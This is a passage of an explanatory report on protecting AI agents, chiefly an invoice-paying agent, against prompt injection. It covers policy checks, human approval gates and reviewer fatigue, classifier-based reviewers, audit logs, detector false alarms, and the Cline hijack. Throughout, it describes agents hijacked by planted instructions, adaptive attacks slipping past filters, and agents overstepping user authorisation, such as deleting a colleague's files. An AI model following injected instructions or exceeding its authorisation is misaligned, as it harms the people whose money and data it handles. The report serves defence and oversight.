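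*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons are unfair to policy checks. The undefended agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products, such as GitHub's Copilot, require the user to approve consequential actions. In the paper's tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was available to give it. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an improved version that takes its own rules into account completed 59.1%. When approvals were available, FIDES needed 18.8 across the completed tasks, compared with 48.2 for the ordinary agent.

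The improved version can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a to-do list with ten items, this replaces ten questions with one. But one careless answer lets an attacker trigger every action requested in the document, so this option suits a colleague's list better than a supplier's invoice.

Kolluri and colleagues mostly work at Microsoft, which developed FIDES, and they assume that a human reviewer would catch every attack. Their comparison is still the more relevant one for a company that would otherwise require approval for every payment. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not replace approvals that guard against the model's own mistakes.

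### Whether to require checks for high-stakes actions

The best argument for requiring fixed rules is that attackers adapt. Ma and colleagues had a language model improve planted texts over six rounds, telling it only how often each one worked. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, a filter that had stopped every standard attack let 28% of the improved attacks through. Systems that track the origin of data are immune to this kind of rewording if their policies are written correctly, because rewording an email doesn't change who sent it. ROPE, one of the systems Ma and colleagues describe as immune, is partly their own work.

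They also found that vague requests are more dangerous. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, and 43% to 64% of the time otherwise. People use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step, so the most useful requests are often the riskiest. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly by refusing to let documents trigger actions.

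Opponents of a requirement can point to the same study, in which the standard attack worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence. Adding DRIFT made the agent fail a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Developers keep improving their models' resistance to prompt injection, and every customer benefits without writing rules. Rules also need maintenance, because a company that changes its purchasing system without updating the check will either block legitimate payments or allow fraudulent ones.

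But the 0.3% figure is for a fixed attack, and the low rate for Opus 5 rose to 90.9% when Anthropic used a stronger attacker. More capable models are also not always more resistant. Xu and colleagues found that within two families of open-weight models, the larger models followed planted instructions more often.

The overhead figures are also a poor guide to the overhead of a narrow requirement, because they come from agents that had every consequential action checked, across a wide range of tasks. The case for requiring checks on high-stakes actions is strong for the invoice agent. The requirement would affect only a few of its tools, the company already has a supplier file and purchase orders, and the payment rule is only a few lines long.

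Checking each action outside the model is weaker for disclosures of private data. A rule can restrict who receives a document only if somebody has recorded who may read it, and most companies have not done so for years of old email. A legal duty to check every disclosure could easily produce labels that nobody maintains. Removing the agent's access to private data, or its means of sending data out, will often protect people better.

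A requirement should also specify a result instead of a design such as CaMeL, because CaMeL's overhead varies so much with the model and the task. For payments, it could require that untrusted content cannot choose the payee or increase the amount without independent confirmation. The invoice company could meet this requirement with its short rule, and a bank could use full taint tracking. If an agent has to act on instructions in strangers' documents, its deployer could not meet the requirement with software alone and would need a person to confirm the payment.

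## Human approval of high-stakes steps

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person accepts or refuses it. The invoice company needs one for changes to a supplier's bank details, because a fixed rule can detect that an account number is new but not whether the supplier really changed banks. Kaptein and colleagues see approval as one step that a policy can call for, and they warn against treating it as a system of governance in itself. The policy must still specify when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the answer allows the agent to do. Otherwise a company's agents will produce more requests than people can review, and an attacker can lead an agent up to the gate through steps that each look harmless.

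### What a gate has to settle

The deployer, rather than the agent, should list the actions that need human approval, since a hijacked agent would classify the attacker's payment as routine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or opening connections that send data out of the network. Based on the company's existing grading of its agent's actions, changes to bank details and emails to new outside addresses are two candidates for the list.

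The list of steps that require approval largely determines how many requests people must review. Suppose a company pays 60 invoices a day and two of its suppliers change banks each week. Requiring approval for every payment would produce 300 requests in a five-day week, but requiring it only for changes of bank details would produce two.

The clerk who started the agent may be the wrong person to approve its high-stakes steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that approvers know the work well enough to judge it and gain nothing from approving it. A clerk whose manager counts cleared invoices does gain from approving, so a colleague who maintains the supplier file would be a better choice.

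An approval should cover one action with exact values. If the agent later submits a different account number, the software should treat that as a new request. Approvals should also expire, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision that the system never checks again. Many products offer a "don't ask again" button, which turns one answer into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, advises against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user is tired of being asked.

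### What the approver sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, some of which are also among the 31, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

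For the invoice agent, a vague request might read, "The agent wants to update a supplier record. Allow?" The clerk can't tell from this whether the agent is correcting a postcode or redirecting €38,000. A usable request, again with invented details, would look more like this:

```
CHANGE OF BANK DETAILS: WAITING FOR APPROVAL
Supplier:         no. 1182, on file since 2019
Account on file:  ends 4471, last paid 3 November
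New account:      ends 9026, different bank, different country
Source:           email received today at 08:12
Effect:           Friday's payment of €38,200 goes to the new account
Check first:      call the supplier on the number in the supplier file
Covers:           this change only; expires in 24 hours
```

Ordinary software should fill in the approval request from the tool call and the company's own records. If the agent wrote the explanation, a hijacked agent would give whatever explanation the attacker wanted.

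The phone call to the supplier is the main safeguard, because even a careful approver cannot tell from the screen whether the supplier asked for the change. The attacker may control the supplier's mailbox, so a reply to the email or a call to any number in it could reach him. The company should therefore call the number in its supplier file, and the agent must be unable to edit that number. Otherwise the attacker could have the number changed first, which looks harmless, and then answer the company's call himself.

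### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rates don't prove that users were careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, though they may have rejected many of those for being poor work rather than for being dangerous.

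Anthropic also tested people directly, through a research firm that hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it followed 50 or more requests, a direct measurement of approval fatigue.

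Anthropic used this result to promote software that replaces the human reviewer, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. People may well be more careful at work. But even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

In a second experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. They blocked about 60% of the seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, so poor wording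 does not explain the misses.

For a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven it should have asked about. This group blocked 54%, so fewer and better-targeted requests did not make people more careful here. A third group wrote its own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and did worst, blocking about 40%. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This is a reason for the deployer to set firm rules instead of leaving them to each user.

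The assistant in Yan's study was overeager, not hijacked, and some of its proposals were sensible. Nearly all participants let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. People might be more likely to refuse a money transfer to a stranger, but a skilled attacker would make the transfer look like payment of a normal invoice.

Practitioners' own accounts are slightly more favorable. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most reported checking requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more closely, which suggests that people save their attention for actions that look serious. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, which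 is enough for an injected instruction to reach the agent.

#### Why attention fails

These findings fit older research on automation. Mitchell and colleagues review work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. They also apply an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has for its rare failures. A clerk who types in every invoice knows which suppliers bank abroad, but after a year of approving an agent's entries may not notice that an account is in the wrong country.

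Sending more approval requests to a human reviewer can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second has the worse outcome because the reviewer tires and starts approving actions without thinking. This result comes from a model of human fatigue, not from observing reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly practise without the agent. Approvers could also record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The most useful suggestion for a company is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the approver catches. The invoice company could plant a false change of bank details every month to measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one from a coding study. The paper acknowledges that such tests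 are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results.

### Letting software decide routine approvals

Vendors have responded by taking people out of most approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which an action classifier replaces the human approver, the default in Claude Code. New sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Codex has a similar option, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle.

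Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Instructions in a poisoned email therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent cannot justify its requests to it. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

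#### The case for software reviewers

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, and its rate stayed the same however long the session had run. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but hardly any had succeeded without auto mode, so the Claude results provide little evidence about how well its classifier works.

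#### The case against them

The classifier did less well on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, mostly at Anthropic, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

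In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks and recorded every action that went beyond what the user was entitled to authorise. The software reviewers approved 54% of these actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. More powerful reviewing models did not reliably do better. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't mention that he was entitled to delete only his own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

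The reviewers were not entirely to blame for wrong approvals, because in 132 of the 143 cases the rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Adding a sentence that stated whose files and which systems the task covered reduced the share of wrong approvals from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26% when the same actions were reviewed again. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents saw the sentence and repeated the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A deployer who uses a software reviewer should clearly write down the limits of each job. The study doesn't show how these reviewers handle hijacked agents, because its prompt injection tasks produced no forbidden actions to review.

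A policy check can often enforce a precise limit without a model's judgement. Automated reviewers are more useful for the many actions that are too varied for fixed rules and too minor for a person's time. They can't confirm a supplier's new bank account, because they can't phone the supplier. Anthropic says its auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

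### Approval with and without a policy check

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared approval with other defences in a single test environment with 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Five of the tools read content such as emails and web pages, and can therefore bring in an attacker's instructions. The other seven take actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing the target setting of industrial equipment. A separate program judged each run by comparing what the agent did with what the user's request allowed.

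The defences are arranged in levels. The lower levels try to make the model resist injections by adding a warning to its instructions, marking untrusted text or having a model look for injections. The higher levels are policy checks outside the model, ranging from a list of permitted tools to permissions tied to the particular task. In this part of the study, the researchers tested each defence against 156 attacks on each of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

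| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the instructions | 65% | 55% |
| Warning and marking of untrusted text | 42% | 40% |
| Marking and a model that detects injections | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on each action's values | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on those values | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task, with a rule on confidential data | 1.3% | 7.7% |
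| Task permissions, marking and detector together | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest policy check in place, the smaller model requested the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger model in 84%, but the check blocked nearly all of these requests. All 14 attacks that got through came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings and wrote a false one. No rule about permitted actions can catch a false report like this, but a person who knows the equipment might.

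For the larger model, marking and detection did even better than the strictest check. However, the attacks were fixed, and nobody had adapted them to fool the detector. The policy check also had an advantage, because its permissions matched the judging program's definition of authorised behaviour, whereas a real company's rules would have gaps.

#### The simulated reviewer

The study's results on human approval are entirely simulated. No person reviewed anything, and the researchers did not combine approval with the real models. Their imaginary reviewer catches a bad request with probability

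*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ,

where *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With *L* at 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of first attempts, but only 36% after ten earlier ones.

Aljumaily and colleagues then simulated the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model and tries everything. With human review but no policy check, the attacker achieved a severe action, such as running their own commands, in every run. Even when the researchers removed reviewer fatigue from the simulation, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of runs by asking repeatedly.

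The strictest policy check alone stopped every severe action and left an average harm of 0.69 on a ten-point scale. Also requiring human approval for severe actions made no difference, because the check had already blocked them. Extending approval to minor actions that the agent took after reading untrusted content cut the average harm by 62%, to 0.26.

That figure depends on assumptions about the reviewer. The reduction ranged from about 43% to 84% across the levels of fatigue tested. Human review also required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task, which would mean 34 requests a day for a company that handles 60 invoices daily. The other result, that human review fails against an attacker who can keep asking, is more convincing because it depends on little more than arithmetic.

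### A cap on requests

Suppose a reviewer catches each bad request with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* bad requests gets through is

1 − *c*ⁿ.

A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests has a 65% chance of letting through at least one of ten. If software refuses everything after the third request, the chance falls to 27%. The table also shows the catch rates from the two experiments.

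| Reviewer catches | One request | Three requests | Ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% (people in Yan's study who approved every action) | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 13.6% (testers in Anthropic's study) | 86% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

A cap on requests does little unless the reviewer is good. Aljumaily and colleagues found something similar when they simulated human review without a policy check. A cap of one request per task reduced the share of runs with severe actions from 100% to 17.3%, but with a cap of eight, severe actions still occurred in 97.8% of runs. The tightest cap also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

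The deployer has to decide what the cap counts. If it applies to each email, an attacker can get around it by sending more emails, so the invoice company would also want a daily limit. But an attacker could then use up that limit to block genuine requests. A day's delay is acceptable for a change to a supplier's bank details, but not for urgent treatment at a hospital.

A better rule would suspend the agent as soon as a reviewer identifies a fraudulent request. The attacker then succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first one. If reviewers catch 90% of fraudulent requests, that happens 10% of the time, however many more the attacker had planned. Products that let the agent continue after a refusal lose this protection.

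The gate's value also depends on how often hijacks reach it. At a success rate of 0.5%, the invoice company expected 1.2 hijacks a year from its 240 poisoned emails. If each hijack leads to one request to change bank details, a reviewer who catches 90% of these requests reduces expected thefts to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about one a year.

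### Does approval only shift the blame?

Critics can argue that an approval gate mainly serves to record that somebody agreed. The vendor decides how many requests appear and what they say, and the deployer decides how much time the approver has to read them, but when money goes missing, the log shows the approver's name. Mitchell and colleagues find that responsibility for oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack most of the means to exercise it. Most of the testers who saw a dangerous command approved it, and it is implausible that more than 900 professionals were each personally at fault.

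The objection is right about gates that appear dozens of times a day, and written duties do not fix them. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers who remain alert to automation bias, but a law cannot keep people attentive through so many requests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly, which at least forces a company to decide in advance whether the clerk is meant to be a safeguard. Whether an approving user should bear the loss is a separate legal question.

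Human approval is a much stronger safeguard when it is needed only twice a week and requires a phone call. The call would also stop a fraudster who uses no injection and simply writes that the supplier has changed banks. It takes a few minutes and protects against a loss that the company may be unable to reverse.

There is still little evidence that human approval works better when it is requested rarely. People say they check deletions more carefully, and Claude Code users reject far more plans than single commands, but participants in Yan's study were no more careful with 10 requests than with 18. None of these experiments tested rare approval requests combined with an outside check. The case for combining them depends more on giving the approver a fact that the attacker doesn't control than on improving the approver's attention.

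Approval gates do not suit every agent. A general assistant that sends 40 emails a day cannot wait for someone to confirm each one by phone, and a person who approves a message to a colleague may overlook one confidential sentence in it. The security of such an agent depends more on limiting its access. Where a gate does make sense, the company can tell whether it is more than a formality by looking at how it treats employees who withhold approval. If it reprimands a clerk for holding up a genuine payment while checking with the supplier by phone, other clerks will stop making those checks.

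## Monitoring, logs and response to a hijack

Access limits, policy checks and approval gates won't stop every attack on the invoice agent, so the company also needs to detect successful attacks quickly. A hijacked agent can keep making payments, and at €5,000 every two minutes it would cost the company €1.2 million if nobody noticed for an eight-hour working day. After detecting a hijack, staff have to undo what they can and establish what happened, because the bank, the supplier, the insurer and perhaps a court will ask.

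### The hijack at Cline

Cline makes a popular open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, it set up a separate agent to answer issues on GitHub, which hosts its code. Issues are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The agent could also run commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this setup left the agent open to prompt injection, and an attacker who hijacked it could then steal the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

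The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He got no substantive answer to this or three later messages, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But its staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which users install Cline's command-line program, and the exposed token stayed valid.

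On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an altered version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in that time. Cline found no stolen user data, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but somebody could have used the same token to publish malware.

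Khan and Cline both treat the agent as the attacker's likely entry point. Neither has published a record showing that the agent read a malicious issue and followed its instructions, so the first step of the attack remains an inference.

### What a log has to contain

An ordinary payment log would show which account the invoice agent paid and when, but not why. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit logs, starts from the questions an investigator must answer: which tool call ran, which safeguard evaluated it, whether a person approved it, and which retrieved content influenced it. For a disputed transfer, *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) adds the question of where the destination account had appeared before the transfer.

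The table applies these questions to a fraudulent change of bank details, with invented entries.

| What to record | Entry | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Content read, and its source | Email received at 08:12 from the supplier's usual address | Where the new account number first appeared |
| Call the model proposed | Change supplier 1182's account to one ending 9026 | What the agent tried to do |
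| Call the software executed | The same change, completed at 10:40 | What actually happened |
| Rule or person that allowed it | Version 12 of the rule; approval by a named colleague, used once | Which safeguard failed |
| Identity used | The invoice agent's own account, in a session the clerk started | Whose access the attacker exploited |

The log needs to record both proposed and executed calls, because the policy check refuses some calls and those refusals are useful warnings. The software around the model should write every entry. If the agent says that the supplier confirmed the change by phone, that is evidence only that the agent said so.

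The log also has to track text that the agent saves and uses later. A planted instruction might enter the agent's memory in March and cause a payment in May. A list of tool calls would show only the payment. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) introduced faults into 120 simulated runs and tried to trace each one to the step where it began. Tool calls alone were enough in 16.7% of the runs. Full records, which link each piece of text to its source, were enough in 98.3%, but only 48.3% when those links were removed. They designed both the records and the faults, so real incidents will probably be harder to trace, but the benefit of recording sources is large.

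When a tool returns text, the software should label the text's source, because an attacker can write a false label into the text itself. The software should also count how often the agent uses each approval, since an agent that retries a task after a crash can make one approved payment twice.

### Where to keep it

The agent should have no write access to its logs, so the software should send each record to a separate store that accepts additions but no changes. If the agent runs on the clerk's computer, the records should leave that computer immediately.

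A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = hash(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If somebody edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in record 501. However, a person who controls the whole store can recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the most recent records. Shah and Kathrotia do not try to defend against this, though the deployer itself may have reasons to alter the log after a loss. They say the Agent Flight Recorder can place fingerprints on a public ledger. It would be simpler for the invoice company to email the latest fingerprint to its auditor every night.

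A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so it will look intact even if the agent makes a payment that bypasses the logging software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. For payments, the bank statement is an especially good independent record because the agent cannot edit it.

### Privacy and storage

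David C suggests that logs may need to include the model's full input and output. For the invoice agent, such logs would hold a second copy of suppliers' emails, bank details and clerks' messages, which would be valuable to a thief. Keeping this copy also conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes storing hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the raw content. An investigator could then confirm that a surviving email is the one the agent read. If nobody kept the email, the hidden instruction could not be recovered from the hash. A plain hash also gives a bank account number little protection, because anyone with a list of likely numbers can hash them all and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which require a secret key to compute, and an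 encrypted store with restricted access for any full text that investigators may need.

A reasonable compromise is to keep times, calls, approvals and hashes for years, but delete the full text after a few months unless an alert gives a reason to preserve it. This is harder for agents with memory. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any text that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory lasts, so a deployer who wants to store less personal data should also delete the agent's memories sooner. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an open research question.

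Text logs take up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 of them take up about half a megabyte, plus whatever full text the company keeps. If each of the invoice company's 60 daily invoices produced 20 records, a year's records would fit on a phone. Screenshots of 1,000 steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, and they capture whatever else was on the screen. For most companies, finding anything useful in the logs is a bigger problem than storing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes logs as often repetitive and loosely structured.

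### Filters and false alarms

Many filters on incoming text use trained classifiers because lists of forbidden phrases are easy to evade. These classifiers can do very well in standard tests but badly on unfamiliar text. The best detector trained in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) wrongly flagged 1.3% of ordinary harmless texts, but about 31% of harmless texts on security topics from public collections. This matters more for an IT department's mailbox, which receives many such texts, than for an accounts mailbox.

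If a detector splits a long document into overlapping pieces and flags the whole document when any piece looks suspicious, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 pieces. If the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece becomes 98% for the document. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one piece in 40,000.

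Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it flags 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of documents that are poisoned, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate,

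share of alerts that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Only 9% of flagged documents are actually poisoned, and catching every poisoned document would barely change that figure. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares detectors by how many attacks they catch when they wrongly flag only 1% of clean texts. Even these results are generous, because the researchers set each detector's threshold using the same clean texts they tested it on. A company would have to choose its threshold in advance.

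Detectors that examine an agent's behaviour have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that rated a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were hijacked and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, only one alert in 250 would be right. The results also depended on which harmless runs the test included, so a vendor's precision figure means little without a description of the test data.

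Alerts can be worth having even if only 9% are real attacks, provided that responding to each one requires little effort and causes little disruption. The company could hold each flagged email until a clerk checks it, which would mean 11 or 12 checks for each real attack. Suspending the agent at every alert would make the agent useless, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

### Signs that the agent has obeyed

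A text filter's alert shows only that somebody may have tried an attack. A call that the policy check refuses is better evidence of a hijack, because it shows that the agent attempted something forbidden, and the two together are stronger still. Suppose the payment check refuses a call after 5% of poisoned emails and 0.1% of clean ones, whether or not the filter has flagged them. Among the 1,094 flagged documents, about five poisoned ones and one clean one would then lead to a refused call, so about 83% of these double alerts would involve a poisoned document. That is enough to justify suspending the agent. Most poisoned emails would trigger no double alert, but mainly because the agent had ignored them.

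Refused and failed calls can also give early warning. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, leaving a trail of failures. Such signs appeared at Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which draws on a public archive of GitHub activity, lists test issues that one account opened and closed on 31 January. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release process between that day and 3 February. Someone who investigated them promptly would have had about two weeks before the altered program appeared. But a careful attacker can rehearse elsewhere, just as Khan tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository.

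The company can also set alerts for actions that its rules permit but that are unusual. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with fixed rules or its normal pattern. The comparison suits the invoice agent, which does the same job every day. For example, two suppliers changing to the same bank account in one week should prompt a phone call. A general assistant has no such routine, and even with the invoice agent, the comparison won't catch an attacker's false invoice if it is for a usual amount.

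Better logs make such alerts more accurate. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers applied detection rules to existing agent logs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. This happened because the logs had no timestamps and rarely recorded approvals, and an authorised payment can look like theft when its approval isn't recorded.

A second model can review whole sessions and flag odd combinations of actions that no rule covers. Because the text in those sessions can mislead this model too, the company should let it raise alerts and rank them by urgency, but not dismiss an alert about a refused payment.

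Outsiders may detect a hijack before any of these systems do, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke in. The invoice company is most likely to learn of one from an unpaid supplier, so it should send complaints about missing payments to a person, because the hijacked agent may otherwise answer them.

### Responding to a hijack

The first step is to pause the agent. Whoever is on duty should have the authority to do this without first proving a hijack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The invoice agent, for example, might still draft payments but no longer be able to send them. Staff should also hold any payments it has already scheduled. They should copy its memory and working files before changing anything, because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence.

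The next step is to revoke every credential the agent could have reached. Cline's staff believed they had done this because npm's management page showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. It had also checked its published releases and correctly found no unauthorised ones, but this check couldn't show whether the old token still worked, and somebody used the token six days after Cline's reply. Cline now requires its staff to test the credential itself, for instance by confirming that it no longer works.

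Staff then quarantine whatever the attack may have contaminated. They need to restore the agent's memory and files to how they were before it read the poisoned email, which may have happened weeks before anybody noticed a problem. They can use the log's links between texts and sources to identify which memories came from that email. The server that runs the model may also hold temporary data from the conversation. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases after the text had been removed, and rebuilding the data fixed every case. Staff also have to remove the email from the mailbox, or the restarted agent will read it again.

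Staff should reverse transactions next, but they should call the bank as soon as they know of a false payment, even if other steps are unfinished. They should also check everything else the agent did while it was exposed. Cline audited every release on four distribution channels since introducing the agent, comparing the npm packages file by file with its source code. The invoice company would compare each payment and change of bank details with information confirmed by the supplier.

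Nobody can recall a leaked contract, and a bank may be unable to recover money that the thief has transferred elsewhere. But if the company's finance system holds the agent's payments for 24 hours, staff who notice a hijack within that time can cancel them all. The delay would matter little for invoices that are due in 30 days.

The company then notifies those affected, such as the supplier whose payment is missing and anyone whose data the agent disclosed. The law may set a deadline for some of these notices. A useful notice tells people what to do. Cline, for example, gave its users the altered version's number, a command to check for it and instructions for removing OpenClaw.

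#### Sharing the attack with others

Other deployers may receive the same poisoned email, and attacks often transfer between models, so the company should also share what it has learned. Cline's security advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected version and the exact times of the attack and the fix. That is enough for someone who needs to remove a bad program, but a deployer protecting another invoice agent would also need the wording of the poisoned email, how it hid the instruction, which model followed the instruction and what the agent did next.

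Publishing all this immediately would give other criminals a working attack. The company can send the full text privately to the agent vendor and the model developer. Until they respond, it can publish a warning that leaves out the wording. A vendor that hosts its product can sometimes protect everyone at once. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let attackers steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the findings became public in June, and that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

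Sharing information helps only if the recipient acts on it. By the time Khan published, the security firm Aikido had described the configuration mistake that Cline made, and Khan's report to Cline had been pending for 39 days. Cline has since begun setting up a formal process for handling such reports, with response deadlines and a monitored inbox.

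## Who is liable for what a hijacked agent does

Suppose an email containing a prompt injection hijacks the invoice agent. The agent sends a supplier's payment of €38,200 to the attacker, and the supplier has to borrow at a high rate to pay its staff. The agent also forwards a customer's name, address and bank details from a refund request in the mailbox to the attacker, who takes out a €6,000 loan in her name. The supplier and the customer did nothing wrong, and both want compensation.

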